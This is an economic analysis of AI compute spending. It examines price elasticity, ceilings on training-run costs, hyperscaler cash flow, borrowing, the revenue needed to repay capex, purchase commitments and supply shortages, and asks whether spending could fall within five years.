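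Nvidia's costs are rising too, which has led it to revise its pricing for its 2028 fiscal year, according to Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*. But Nvidia could cut prices sharply if demand weakens. Eastmoney's *直击英伟达财报电话会 Token降价、旧芯片涨租* (2026) reports that its gross margin was 74.8% in the quarter to October, so production costs were about a quarter of revenue. Nvidia could halve its prices and still have a gross margin of about 50%. In a slump, price-performance might therefore improve very quickly, and spending might fall much further than the amount of compute bought.

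### Whether greater efficiency cuts spending

A common argument for falling spending is that AI companies will soon need fewer chips to do the same work. Whether they then spend less depends on the price elasticity of demand, the percentage rise in the quantity bought when the price falls by 1%. If the elasticity, *ε*, is constant,

new spending ÷ old spending = (new price ÷ old price)^(1 − *ε*)

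If the price of compute halves and the elasticity of demand is 1.5, customers buy 2.8 times as much and spend 41% more. If the elasticity is 0.5, they buy only 1.4 times as much and spend 29% less. Spending stays the same if the elasticity is exactly 1.

A more efficient algorithm has the same effect on spending as a price cut. If a new method gets the same result from half the compute, the price of the result halves even if chip prices stay the same. With an elasticity of 1.5, users want 2.8 times as many results, each needing half as much compute, so total compute and spending both rise by 41%. With an elasticity of 0.5, both fall by 29%.

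In an early example from CSET, the compute needed to match AlexNet fell to 1/25 of its 2012 level by 2018, while the compute used in the largest training runs rose more than 1,000-fold, even with Epoch's low figure for AlphaGo Zero. Developers used the savings to attempt harder tasks, but they might have scaled up without the savings, so we can't calculate the elasticity from this comparison.

Investors acted on the efficiency argument in January 2025. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, had released a model that competed with leading American ones, and had said that the final training run for the underlying model cost under $6 million. On 27 January, Nvidia's shares fell about 17%, reducing its market value by nearly $600 billion.

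DeepSeek's efficiency did not bring a quick fall in chip spending. In Epoch's sales table, spending grew in every quarter of 2025 and reached $60 billion in the last, 56% more than a year earlier after inflation. Nvidia (2026) reported revenue of $68.1 billion for the quarter to 25 January 2026, up 73% from a year earlier. In the quarter to October 2026, its data-centre revenue was 110% higher than a year earlier. These figures don't show that DeepSeek's efficiency caused the increase, because other reasons to buy chips were growing at the same time.

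The argument returned in 2026 when the price of tokens fell. Developers usually charge by the token, a small piece of text that a model reads or writes. Phillips (2026), in *The AI boom has a new complication*, wrote that the drop raised questions about a boom that depends on supposedly bottomless demand for computing power. But prices had already been falling for years while spending rose. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the price per token for a given level of performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025. Quarterly spending on AI chips grew more than fivefold over about the same period.

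More recent data give the argument some support. EconoTimes' *OpenRouter Paid Token Use Rose 44-Fold as Average Prices Fell* (2026) covers OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers buy access to many companies' models. Between early January and mid-November 2026, paid token use there grew 44-fold and the average price fell 83%, so spending grew 7.6-fold. But the measured elasticity dropped from 5.5 in the second quarter to 1.2 in the fourth. In the latest four-week comparison, token use rose 39% and spending didn't grow, which implies an elasticity of about 1.

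These figures are a poor guide to demand for compute. By November, automated agents were sending 79% of OpenRouter's tokens, up from 19% a year earlier, according to OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026). Agents reread their own work many times, and developers charge much less for text a model has recently processed (a tenth of the normal input price for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna). More rereading therefore lowers the average price and raises the token count without adding much compute. Some price cuts may also reflect competition more than efficiency. *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%* (Woolf, 2026) reproduces an OpenAI chart in which Luna would have cost more per task than a DeepSeek model without its 80% price cut. If a developer accepts less profit per token, each token still takes the same compute, so extra use still requires extra chips.

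Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief and interim chief executive, told investors in November that lower token prices were increasing demand for compute. Nvidia has an interest in saying so, and the growth in token counts that Kress cited doesn't prove it. Rents are better evidence, because they should have fallen if cheaper tokens had left the industry with more compute than it could use. Kress said that customers were renewing leases on Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100, at up to twice the original price, and that rents for the newer B300 had risen more than 60% since its launch. Independent price data also show rents rising.

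The efficiency argument would hold if users already had nearly all the AI work they wanted and would buy little more at a lower price. Even then, new uses could keep spending up. If compute gets 1.4 times cheaper each year and the elasticity is 0.5, spending falls only if demand at unchanged prices grows by less than about 18% a year. If users don't respond to price at all, the threshold is 40%.

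## Estimating the most that could be spent

Spending on a single training run can't keep tripling every year, because before long no company or government could afford one. The largest known run cost about $500 million, and at the growth rates measured so far, the record would reach $20 billion between mid-2028 and autumn 2029. A cost ceiling is the most that a given payer could or would spend on compute. Forecasters can use it to estimate when growth has to slow, but it implies a fall in spending only if it drops below what companies already spend.

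### Counting tenfold rises

In July 2018, Carey asked how long the growth in compute that OpenAI had just measured could last. The method needs the cost of the largest experiment today, the most anyone would pay for one, and the time costs take to rise tenfold:

years left = years per tenfold rise × log₁₀(ceiling ÷ current cost)

The logarithm is the number of tenfold rises between the starting cost and the ceiling. Carey put the starting cost at $10 million, for AlphaGo Zero, and the time for a tenfold rise at 1.1 to 1.4 years. The ceiling for a company was $20 billion, roughly what Amazon or Google then spent on research and development in a year. That is 2,000 times the starting cost, or 3.3 tenfold rises, which would take 3.7 to 4.6 years. The ceiling for the US government was $200 billion, or 1% of GDP, which allows 4.3 tenfold rises over 4.9 to 6 years. Correcting the slip in Carey's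 growth rate shortens these times by three to six months.

Specialised chips might also make compute 1,000 times cheaper, on top of ordinary progress. That would allow three more tenfold rises in compute and add three to four years to the trend, so Carey's full range is 3.5 to 10 years. Carey called these figures upper bounds because growth could stop sooner if AI research proved less useful than people expected. For the trend to last much more than a decade, the whole economy would have to start growing tenfold a year.

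The $10 million was a rough guess that included preliminary experiments. Carey reached it partly by assuming that computing cost Google a tenth of what it charged the public. Epoch AI much later estimated that AlphaGo Zero's training run alone cost $600,000. The table starts from $10 million, a $200 billion ceiling and a tenfold rise every 1.25 years (6.3 times a year), then changes one input at a time.

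| Change | Tenfold rises left | Years left |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3 | 5.4 |
| Ceiling of $20 billion | 3.3 | 4.1 |
| Ceiling of $2 trillion | 5.3 | 6.6 |
| Starting cost of $600,000 | 5.5 | 6.9 |
| Costs grow 3.5 times a year | 4.3 | 7.9 |
| Costs grow 2.4 times a year | 4.3 | 11.3 |

The growth rate affects the date most. Growth of 2.4 times a year delays it by almost six years, while a ceiling ten times too high or too low moves it by only 1.25 years, the time a tenfold rise takes at the growth rate used here. An error in the ceiling matters more when growth is slow. At 2.4 times a year, a tenfold rise takes 2.6 years, so a tenfold error would shift the date by about half the length of a five-year forecast.

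### The same ceiling with slower growth

In 2022 the researchers who had measured a doubling time of about six months repeated the calculation with their own growth rate. They found that the trend could continue for about eight more years if compute got ten times cheaper every 12 years. It could last 12 years if compute got ten times cheaper every seven years and specialised hardware helped a little, or 18 if compute got ten times cheaper every four years and specialised hardware helped a lot. They weighted these scenarios at 75%, 20% and 5%, which gave an average of a little over nine years, until 2031.

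In all three scenarios, costs rise by just over four orders of magnitude before reaching the ceiling, about the same as in Carey's government case, so the later dates come from slower growth and better hardware. The researchers' simulations also continue past the ceiling, with compute growth slowing gradually towards a doubling time of about 20 months. Chips have been getting cheaper at close to that rate, so spending would roughly level off.

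Ajeya Cotra's 2020 draft report on when transformative AI might become affordable also used 1% of GDP. According to *Transformative AI and Compute*, Cotra started from the shares of GDP spent on the Manhattan Project and the Apollo program, then raised the figure to 1% of the largest economy's GDP for up to five years because AI would be more valuable. Cotra assumed the whole project would cost five times as much as its final training run, so spending 1% a year for five years would leave 1% of one year's GDP for that run.

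Cotra and Carey agreed on this ceiling, but Cotra expected spending to approach it much more slowly. Cotra forecast that the most expensive run would cost $1 billion in 2025 and that the cost would then double every two years, which means multiplying by 1.4 each year. At that pace it would reach 1% of GDP in the 2040s, nearly two decades after the date of about 2024 implied by Carey's faster growth.

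### What a government could spend

The 1% figure is only loosely based on history. Carey took it from the Manhattan Project, whose $2 billion cost was nearly 1% of US GDP in 1945, but the project spent that money over three years. Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?*, put its peak year at 0.4% of GDP, equivalent to about $122 billion today. They put NASA's peak during Apollo at 0.8%, or $244 billion. Carey's figures for NASA, $4.5 billion in an economy of $815 billion, give 0.55%. These differences hardly affect the date, because 1% is only 2.5 times 0.4%.

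Berg and Ho then estimated how much computing the money would buy. They assumed spending of $244 billion a year for three years, with 80% going to hardware and price-performance improving by a factor of 1.3 each year. Using all those chips for 100 days, at 40% of top speed and with 8-bit numbers, would provide 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. A separate estimate, based on projected Nvidia sales to US customers, was about 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP. They concluded that a national project could do a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2027, 400 times the compute used to train Grok 4. They weren't predicting such a project, and they ignored how much a buyer of that size would raise chip prices.

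Companies have already passed these historical peaks. Three years at Apollo's peak share of GDP comes to $732 billion, about what Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together plan to spend on capex in 2026. Even the rough minimum for AI alone, $470–490 billion, is about twice the figure for Apollo's peak year. Government precedents are a poor guide to what companies will spend because Apollo had no customers to pay the money back. A company that expects a profit can raise money as long as lenders and investors believe the profit will come.

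### Why company ceilings move

Google's research and development budget was $16.6 billion in 2017. Alphabet's capital expenditure (capex) guidance for 2026 is $195–205 billion, about 12 times as much. The two figures measure different things, since a research budget includes salaries and capex pays for equipment that serves many customers. Even so, the 2017 research budget wasn't a lasting limit on what the company could spend on computing.

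Cash flow is a better guide to what a company can afford, though borrowing lets it spend more for a while. Most organisations can spend much less than Alphabet. Cottier and colleagues calculated that if costs kept growing by a factor of 2.4 each year, the largest training runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027, and only the best-funded organisations could pay for them.

A limit on spending for one training run also does not limit a company's total spending on compute. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent $5 billion on research compute in 2024, about 10% of it on the final runs of released models. The rest paid for experiments, generating training data and other research. The share spent on final runs was about 12% at Z.ai and 23% at MiniMax, two much smaller Chinese companies.

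Serving users adds to the total. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, Anthropic's bill for compute and infrastructure was almost $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, about 20 times the cost of the largest known training run. Spending is also spread across many developers. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10–15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five best-resourced developers together probably used less than half. Even if the cost of the largest training run stopped growing at $20 billion, total spending could keep rising through more experiments, users and companies.

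The largest run can also grow without a rise in total spending. Berg and Ho calculate that combining US companies' compute under one organisation would make the largest project four to five times bigger.

The size of the economy sets a crude limit on the whole industry's spending. If the four hyperscalers' capex kept growing 84% a year, their yearly total would reach about $15 trillion in five years, half of today's US GDP. Growth will almost certainly slow long before then. But the four companies could spend about four times as much as they do now before reaching 10% of US GDP, so this limit is no reason to expect spending to fall.

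### The calculation with current figures

Grok 4 is the natural starting point today for a single training run. Epoch AI estimated its cost in two ways. The first multiplied 246 million hours of H100 time by a rent of about $2 an hour, and the second added electricity to the value the chips lost during training. Both gave $490 million, but both used the same estimate of chip time, which was based on xAI's often vague public statements. If that estimate is wrong by a factor of three, the dates below move by about 11 to 15 months.

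The table starts from $500 million in July 2025, when xAI released Grok 4. The last row uses 1% of US GDP, with GDP inferred from Berg and Ho's figures.

| Ceiling on one run | Tenfold rises left | Date at 2.4 times a year | Date at 3.5 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 billion | 1.6 | Autumn 2029 | Mid-2028 |
| $200 billion | 2.6 | Spring 2032 | Spring 2030 |
| $305 billion | 2.8 | Late 2032 | Summer 2030 |

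For a company, the $20 billion row is the realistic one, even though Alphabet now spends ten times that in a year. The $500 million is an amortised cost, so the ceiling must be amortised too. If a company spent $200 billion, a year of Alphabet-sized capex, on one cluster and trained on it for three months, the run would use up about 8% of the cluster's value at Cottier and colleagues' rate of depreciation. That would be a cost of about $16 billion. Comparing $500 million directly with $200 billion would put the date two to three years too late.

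If the cost of record-setting runs grows about threefold a year, which is the fairest estimate, it would reach $20 billion in late 2028. All the dates assume that the record has kept rising since Grok 4. If no run has beaten Grok 4 by December 2026, the dates move about 17 months later, and the cost would reach $20 billion between late 2029 and early 2031. Both cases fall within five years, so the cost of the largest run will likely be growing more slowly by the end of 2031 than it has since 2020, unless companies become willing to spend several years' capex on one cluster.

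### The case for a slowdown after 2028

Nesov (2025), in *Slowdown After 2028*, applied a ceiling to the cost of a whole training system, including its chips, networking and buildings. Training systems in 2024, with about 100,000 H100s, cost $4–5 billion. The compute planned for OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, in 2026 would cost $22–28 billion, so costs were multiplying by about 2.35 each year. On that trend, a system would cost $140 billion in 2028, which Nesov thought borderline plausible, and $770 billion in 2030, which probably couldn't happen unless AI had become far more capable by then.

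When funding stops rising, compute can grow only as fast as hardware gets cheaper, by a factor of about 1.4 a year. Nesov calculated that training systems would become about 2,000 times more powerful between 2022 and 2028, and that the next 2,000-fold increase would take another 22 years. The argument depends on AI failing to deliver a transformative commercial success by about 2029. Nesov didn't particularly expect that failure but couldn't rule it out.

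The 2028 system may arrive late. It would have the computing power of about 15 million H100s, while the largest data centre Epoch AI lists for January 2028, Meta's Hyperion, should have the equivalent of 3.7 million. Nesov wrote in the comments that a two-gigawatt site was more likely in 2028, with five-gigawatt sites for a single AI company following in 2029–2031. A five-gigawatt site would cost about $200 billion, which fits Epoch AI's estimate of $38 billion per gigawatt.

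One commenter on Nesov's post pointed out that Nvidia's profit margins could mostly disappear, cutting the cost of a data centre by 30–60%. Nesov answered that a company with $140 billion to spend would then buy more chips. Lower margins would therefore speed up compute growth for a while without changing the ceiling on spending. Another reader worried that if spending on chips levels off, the research budgets of chip designers may too, and hardware might then stop getting cheaper.

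A third commenter argued from chip supply that compute would grow by a factor of about 1.56 a year after the slowdown, faster than Nesov's 1.4, because chip production might grow by a factor of 1.3 a year and each chip's efficiency by 1.2. Nesov reached nearly the same figure from past investment. The largest projects of the dot-com boom cost $19–26 billion in 2025 dollars, and 25 years later the hyperscalers could each afford about $80 billion a year, three to four times as much. A similar rise after 2028 would mean spending growth of roughly 10% a year, which would bring the second 2,000-fold increase forward from 2050 to about 2045.

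However, Nesov forecast "wailing and gnashing of teeth in the early 2030s", then faster growth from a lower base, rather than a smooth 10% a year. Nesov's reasoning was that a slowdown would bankrupt many AI companies or make them irrelevant. The ceiling calculation alone implies that spending would level off. Predicting a fall also requires the premise that many companies depend on growth to survive. The $80 billion figure is also quickly out of date, since Alphabet and Amazon each plan to spend well over twice that in 2026.

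When a reader asked what revenue would justify such investments, Nesov pointed to the market AI companies could reach. If AI doesn't get much better, a winning company might settle at around $100 billion a year, as today's technology giants have, and would probably never have a trillion-dollar capex budget. If AI gets good enough to do much of people's jobs, the market is some share of the tens of trillions of dollars that employers worldwide pay in wages each year. The reader replied that such estimates are very speculative, and that investors can instead look at what earlier data centres earned before paying for more. If those earnings disappoint, the most investors will spend next year could be less than companies spent this year.

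## Checking whether revenue, cash and borrowing can pay for it

The largest companies can pay for their AI plans for now, but most of them use money from lenders and shareholders as well as cash from their own operations. Over the 12 months to September 2026, the combined free cash flow (cash from operations minus capex) of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta fell 70%, to about $62 billion. Lenders and shareholders will keep supplying money only while they expect AI revenue to grow enough to repay them.

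### From users to chip makers

People and businesses pay AI developers for subscriptions and tokens. Developers use this revenue and money from investors to pay cloud companies for computing, and cloud companies buy chips and buildings. Each company's spending is the next one's revenue, but only users' payments come from customers outside the industry.

OpenAI's revenue covered about half its costs in the third quarter of 2026. The Next Web reported in November that the company took in $10 billion that quarter and had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion. On that measure its costs were about $21 billion, so investors had to cover the difference.

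Nvidia's revenue of $115.8 billion in the quarter to October was more than 11 times OpenAI's. This suggests that chip sales depend heavily on revenue that buyers expect but don't yet have. The comparison overstates the gap, though, because many other companies use Nvidia's chips and buyers have years to earn back the price of each one.

Some suppliers also finance their customers. Suppose a chip maker invests $10 billion in a developer. The developer spends the money on renting computing from a cloud company, which spends it on the chip maker's products. The chip maker's sales rise by $10 billion, although no user has paid for anything. At Nvidia's gross margin of about 75%, the chips cost only about $2.5 billion to make, so the chip maker gets its stake in the developer cheaply. If the developer fails, the chip maker loses a customer and has to write off its investment at the same time,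 and its earlier sales will have overstated demand.

Alphabet is a supplier, an investor and a guarantor. Its revenue backlog, the work customers have ordered but not yet paid for, includes a $16.8 billion contract with Crux AI, according to *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026). Rijo adds that Crux AI is a joint venture in which Google owns a minority stake, and that Alphabet has guaranteed up to $98.5 billion of other firms' obligations on data centres and power equipment. Alphabet (2026) reports that it has also promised $20 billion to one private company if that company meets operational and financial targets by 2030.

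Crux AI accounts for only 3% of Alphabet's backlog, so that contract alone doesn't make Alphabet's orders circular. Alphabet's reported profits depend more on the value of other companies. Gains on shares it owns added $135.9 billion to pre-tax profit in the first half of 2026, and losses on them subtracted $8.7 billion in the third quarter. These gains don't provide cash for data centres unless Alphabet sells the shares.

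### Cash positions in late 2026

Free cash flow varies widely among the four companies that make up the $62 billion total. Over the 12 months, Amazon's was minus $42.4 billion and Alphabet's was $19.7 billion, which leaves about $85 billion for Microsoft and Meta together. Fitzgerald points out that Amazon, Alphabet and Meta all had negative free cash flow in the third quarter alone. Microsoft's cash flow was well above expectations, and Asharq Al-Awsat's *Microsoft's Cloud Growth, Cash Flow Offer Respite from AI Spending Fears* (2026) describes a widening divide between companies that can fund their own spending and rivals that need capital markets.

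Alphabet's free cash flow for the quarter was minus $9.1 billion, and its capex was 121% of its operating cash flow, according to *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (Rijo, 2026). The shortfall included two unusual items, a $5.2 billion European fine and $3.2 billion spent building up inventory. Without them, free cash flow would have been about minus $0.7 billion.

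The next quarter is likely to be worse. Alphabet needs to spend another $63–73 billion to meet its 2026 guidance, while its operations brought in an average of $42 billion a quarter from January to September. If they bring in that much again, the shortfall will be $21–31 billion.

A company can have negative free cash flow and still be profitable, because it pays for a server at once but spreads the cost over six years when calculating profit. Alphabet's operating income rose 30% in the same quarter, to $40.6 billion. The gap between cash and profit will narrow, though, as depreciation catches up with capex and reduces profit. Alphabet's capex in the first nine months of 2026 was $132 billion and its depreciation was $22 billion. *Purchase Commitments, Explained* (Sean, 2026) reports that Alphabet also owned $145 billion of equipment and buildings that were not yet in service. If those assets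 are 65% servers lasting six years and 35% buildings lasting 20, they will add about $18 billion a year to depreciation once they are in service.

In August 2026, S&P Global Ratings' *AI Infrastructure Investment To Exceed $1.3 Trillion By 2027* (2026) forecast that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, Oracle and SpaceX would all have negative free cash flow in 2026 and 2027, with no recovery until 2029. Microsoft's recent results fit the 2026 forecast poorly. For the recovery, S&P assumes that 2028 will be a turning point, when revenue growth speeds up and capex growth slows. In its main scenario, spending therefore keeps rising while cash flow recovers, but a fall in spending becomes more likely if revenue doesn't grow as expected. S&P has already pushed back the recovery date, having expected earlier in the year that cash flow would start to recover in 2027 or 2028, according to The DESK's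 *Hyperscaler spending rings credit alarm bells* (2026).

### How much companies are borrowing

Companies had issued $599 billion of AI-related debt in 2026 by late November, compared with $226 billion in all of 2025, according to 金融界's *全球AI相关债务发行今年迄今达5990亿美元 较2025年全年翻倍有余* (2026). Most of it came from investment-grade borrowers, which rating agencies consider unlikely to default. EconoTimes' *AI-Related Debt Issuance Estimate Reaches $599 Billion in 2026* (2026) reports that the Federal Reserve's measure had passed $680 billion by October. The two totals use different definitions, so they can't be compared directly.

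Large cloud companies and data-centre developers had issued nearly $368 billion of bonds by late October, more than six times as much as a year earlier, according to 金融界's *AI融资热潮席卷全球债市！年内发行规模达6.61万亿美元创历史新高 科技巨头成借债主力* (2026). 中财网's *科技巨头万亿发债推AI基建 信用市场风险与机遇并存* (2026) gives about $63 billion for Amazon, $45 billion for Alphabet and $25 billion each for Meta and Oracle, but these company figures may be incomplete. Alphabet's accounts show $51.8 billion of notes in the first half of the year and another $28.7 billion in the third quarter, so the $45 billion probably leaves out some currencies.

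New debt rose from 9% of hyperscalers' capex in fiscal 2024 to 32% in the 12 months to mid-2026, according to FactSet (2026). Companies are also raising money from shareholders, and Alphabet priced an $84.75 billion share sale in June. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (December 2025) cited industry estimates of more than $5 trillion of AI infrastructure spending over five years. The Bank expected about half of that to come from outside financing, mostly debt. If that is right, borrowing still has further to rise.

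Bond totals miss part of the borrowing because hyperscalers also make deals with private credit firms, which lend investors' money directly. These deals often go through separate companies whose debt stays off the hyperscaler's balance sheet. Officials at the Bank for International Settlements warned in March that the deals tie insurers and private credit funds more closely to hyperscalers, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Hyperscalers’ Shadow Borrowing Bolsters Private Credit Risks* (2026). Private credit is hard to total because even the Federal Reserve's measure excludes some private placements, which are debt sold to a few investors without a public offering. The Federal Reserve also counts more than $1 trillion of leases that have yet to begin and more than $2 trillion of guarantees and contract commitments. These are promises of future payments, so adding them to debt would overstate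 what the companies owe today.

Alphabet can service the same debt much more easily than a small company can. Its second-quarter interest bill was about $1.6 billion, equal to 4% of its third-quarter operating income. It sold $20 billion of dollar notes at an average rate of 4.8%, and some of its sterling notes aren't due until 2126.

A neocloud has no advertising business to fall back on. If it borrows $1 billion at 9% to buy chips and repays the loan in equal yearly instalments over five years, it owes $257 million a year. If the chips earn $350 million a year after running costs, a 27% fall in those earnings leaves it unable to pay. It would have to stop buying new chips well before that. Smaller companies also take out short-term loans and rely on replacing them later. Core Scientific, a data-centre company, has taken out a $1.125 billion bridge loan, according to a headline in Moltzen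 (2026), *The $50 Billion Week and the Buildout’s Debt Challenge*.

Oracle is between these extremes. PPC Land reports that S&P cut Oracle's credit rating in July 2026 and admitted it had underestimated how much the company would need to invest. Oracle plans capex of $90–95 billion in the fiscal year to May 2027, and S&P expects it to spend nearly $42 billion more than its operations bring in. A company in that position depends on lenders every year, so it would have to cut spending soon after they lost confidence.

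### Revenue and orders

Demand for cloud computing is growing very fast. Google Cloud's revenue doubled in a year to $30.7 billion in the third quarter, and its chief executive, Thomas Kurian, described "extraordinary demand" from AI labs, financial firms and other businesses, according to 凤凰网's *自由现金流首次转负，科技巨头AI投资引发担忧* (2026). Revenue at Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, rose 48% to $33.2 billion. But part of Google's growth came from selling complete systems of its AI chips, which brings in money once instead of every month as renting does.

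*Alphabet 2Q26* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that Google Cloud's backlog was $514 billion in June, and Alphabet reported a total backlog of $567.7 billion in September. That is more than four and a half years of revenue at Google Cloud's current pace. However, collecting that revenue depends on customers being able to pay, and some of the largest buyers of computing are developers that lose money.

That makes OpenAI's revenue important. According to Fortune, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue (the latest monthly revenue multiplied by 12) was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly unchanged from two months earlier. OpenAI said it was growing rapidly. Axios reported in October that a widely reported September figure of $70 billion counted sales through partners in full, so the lower November figure is not evidence of a collapse. Two months is also a short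 period, and third-quarter revenue was almost three times that of a year earlier. But OpenAI's spending plans require growth, and if revenue stayed flat for a year, investors would have to cover a widening gap between revenue and spending.

Anthropic also counts partner sales in full, so its revenue isn't directly comparable with OpenAI's. In the third quarter, Anthropic's compute and infrastructure bill was almost $10 billion, about as much as OpenAI's entire revenue. Serious weakness at either company would quickly reduce the cloud companies' orders.

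### How much revenue $1 trillion of capex needs

Suppose companies spend $1 trillion on AI data centres, with 65% going to servers that last six years and 35% to buildings that last 20. Depreciation is then

$650 billion ÷ 6 + $350 billion ÷ 20 = about $126 billion a year

The owners must also pay to run the data centres. At Epoch AI's estimate of $38 billion per gigawatt, $1 trillion buys about 26 gigawatts of capacity. Electricity to run all of it continuously would cost about $18 billion a year at $80 per megawatt-hour, so $50 billion a year is a plausible assumption for electricity, staff and repairs together.

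Investors also want a return. If they require 10% a year before tax on the money they haven't yet got back, equal yearly payments would have to include about $65 billion on top of depreciation. The revenue needed is then about $240 billion a year, or 24 cents for each dollar of capex. Only the servers' working life varies in the table. Amounts are in billions of dollars a year, and one row doesn't add up exactly because of rounding.

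| Servers last | Depreciation | Running costs | Return | Revenue needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 234 | 50 | 68 | 352 |
| 4 years | 180 | 50 | 66 | 296 |
| 5 years | 148 | 50 | 65 | 263 |
| 6 years | 126 | 50 | 65 | 240 |
| 8 years | 99 | 50 | 64 | 213 |

Cutting the servers' life from six years to three raises the revenue needed by nearly half. A server can also lose most of its value while it still works. If price-performance improves 1.4 times a year, a new chip after six years does about 7.5 times as much work per dollar, so the old one could rent for only a small fraction of its original price in a market with plenty of supply. If server rents fell at the same pace, about 29% a year, first-year revenue would have to be about $362 billion to earn the same return.

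Rising rental prices for six-year-old A100s support the longer estimates of server life. But chips are scarce now, which keeps old hardware valuable. The same servers could lose value quickly if supply caught up with demand.

The revenue required also builds up with each year of spending. If companies spent $1 trillion every year for six years, they would need about $1.4 trillion of yearly revenue by the end. Even holding spending level at that amount therefore requires a large and continuing rise in what customers pay. This revenue has to reach the owners of the data centres, so users would have to pay more than that in total to cover developers' staff and other costs.

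### Which commitments delay a fall

Companies have already promised to buy a great deal of equipment, so a loss of confidence would take time to reduce their spending. A purchase commitment is a contract to buy something that the supplier hasn't delivered yet. Sean compiled the figures below from filings for the end of September 2026 and warns that the companies count commitments differently, so the totals shouldn't be added.

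| | Total | Due soonest | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | $924.4bn | $213.4bn within 12 months | Chips and other parts, energy, content and open orders |
| Meta | $454.5bn | $167.3bn by the end of 2027 | Contracts it can't cancel, including rented cloud computing |
| Amazon | $159.6bn | $77.9bn by the end of 2027 | Property and equipment, excluding most cancellable orders |

Alphabet's total is the largest partly because it includes the maximum amount when a contract's price or volume can vary. The total also includes about $122 billion that is mainly open purchase orders, which buyers can often cancel. Long-term supply agreements are firmer, and Alphabet's energy contracts generally require it to pay for a minimum amount of power even if it doesn't use it. Most of these contracts also have substantial termination fees.

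The $213 billion due within a year is more than Alphabet's capex guidance for 2026. Some of it will pay for energy, video rights and parts for systems that Alphabet sells, so it isn't a forecast of capex. But Alphabet would have to cancel or renegotiate contracts on a large scale to cut its spending sharply before late 2027. Suppliers that want its future business might agree to postpone deliveries. The remaining $711 billion would average about $167 billion a year if it all fell due by the end of 2031, but some of the energy contracts run to 2054.

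Amazon has much more freedom. Its commitments for property and equipment are $63.9 billion for 2027 and only about $25 billion for 2028, which is little more than a tenth of its planned capex for 2026. Microsoft doesn't publish a comparable total. Existing contracts therefore make a large fall in spending unlikely in 2027, but they offer much less protection against one in 2029 or 2030 unless the companies keep signing new ones. They have kept signing so far, and Alphabet's commitments under contracts lasting more than a year rose from $707 billion in June to $802 billion in September.

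Leases could keep payments for data centres rising even while capex falls. Meta, Amazon and Alphabet have signed about $651 billion of leases that haven't started. Moody's (2026) cautions in *Hyperscalers' reported AI-related lease commitments may understate economic risk* that such figures depend on accounting rules and on judgements about the future.

### A bubble, or real demand?

People who call the boom a bubble point first to weak demand from customers. Barclays analysts quoted in *Data centre and cloud shares slide amid AI gloom* (Kobie, 2026) said that ordinary businesses spend just 5% of their IT budgets on AI. The analysts thought that expensive memory explained strong sales of business hardware better than a move to AI did. Gartner, a research firm, warned at the same time that demand from businesses and consumers wasn't enough to support the spending. Shares in CoreWeave, one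 of the largest neoclouds, fell 15% that week, and Oracle's fell 9%.

The older businesses that pay for AI are also slowing. Google's search revenue grew 19% in the first quarter, 17% in the second and 12% in the third. Chittum reports that Alphabet's shares fell almost 13% after the third-quarter results, a loss of $500 billion in market value. They fell even though Alphabet's cloud revenue had doubled, which suggests that investors will not accept growth at any cost.

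A share of 5% can support either side, since businesses that spend little on AI now have room to spend more. Cloud revenue is better evidence that demand is real, because it is money customers have paid. Google Cloud and Azure together took in about $26 billion more in the third quarter than a year earlier, or $105 billion more at an annual rate. Alphabet and Microsoft plan to spend about $370 billion on capex in 2026. Each dollar of that spending needs 24 cents of new yearly revenue to pay off, or about $89 billion in total, which growth at the current pace would cover.

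The margin is thin. If servers last only four years, the requirement rises to about $110 billion, slightly more than the $105 billion of growth. Some of that growth has nothing to do with AI, and some comes from AI developers who pay with investors' money. If half of it came from developers whose own customers covered only half their costs, users would be paying for about $79 billion, which is less than the requirement even if servers last six years. On the other hand, Alphabet's capex also serves search and advertising, whose revenue isn't in the comparison, and much of the equipment bought in 2026 isn't producing revenue yet.

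The evidence on debt is also mixed. Since the end of 2024, the big cloud companies' debt has risen by $365 billion, while their yearly earnings before interest, tax and depreciation have risen by $323 billion, according to 中财网. They could repay the extra debt with little more than a year of the extra earnings if they spent those earnings on nothing else. But earnings before depreciation leave out the cost of the servers, the largest expense in the payback example.

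The evidence suggests that there is real demand for the computing companies have already built. It offers weaker support for demand for the much larger amounts they plan to build, because paying for those would take several more years of rapid revenue growth. Spending is a bubble in this sense if it exceeds what customers will pay in time to cover it, even if the products are useful.

Lenders may judge that before customers do. In *Who pays for the AI revolution?*, Brill (2026), who runs North American investment-grade credit at the fund manager Invesco, argues that credit may determine the pace of the boom. Investment-grade companies still pay only about 0.7 percentage points more than the government to borrow. But 中财网 reports that investors now look harder at whether projects will finish on time and what collateral backs them, and already demand more from Oracle.

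## Checking chips, power, construction times and regulation

Even companies with plenty of cash can buy only as much compute as suppliers can make, house and power. In 2026, shortages raised prices and delayed some data centres by months, but hyperscalers' spending kept growing fast. Over five years, physical limits are more likely to slow spending growth than to cause a fall by themselves.

### How a shortage affects spending

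A shortage always reduces the compute that buyers get, but it can raise or lower their total spending. Suppose buyers want three times as much compute as last year at last year's price, but suppliers can deliver only twice as much. The price then rises until demand matches supply. If the price elasticity of demand is 1.5, the price rises 31% and spending grows 2.6-fold instead of threefold. If the elasticity is 0.5, the price rises 2.25-fold and spending grows 4.5-fold, which is 50% more than buyers would have spent without the shortage.

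Shortages of parts such as memory tend to raise spending, because the parts go to the highest bidder. Unfinished sites, such as those without a grid connection, tend to postpone spending. Paying more may not bring the connection forward, and companies have little reason to buy servers they can't switch on.

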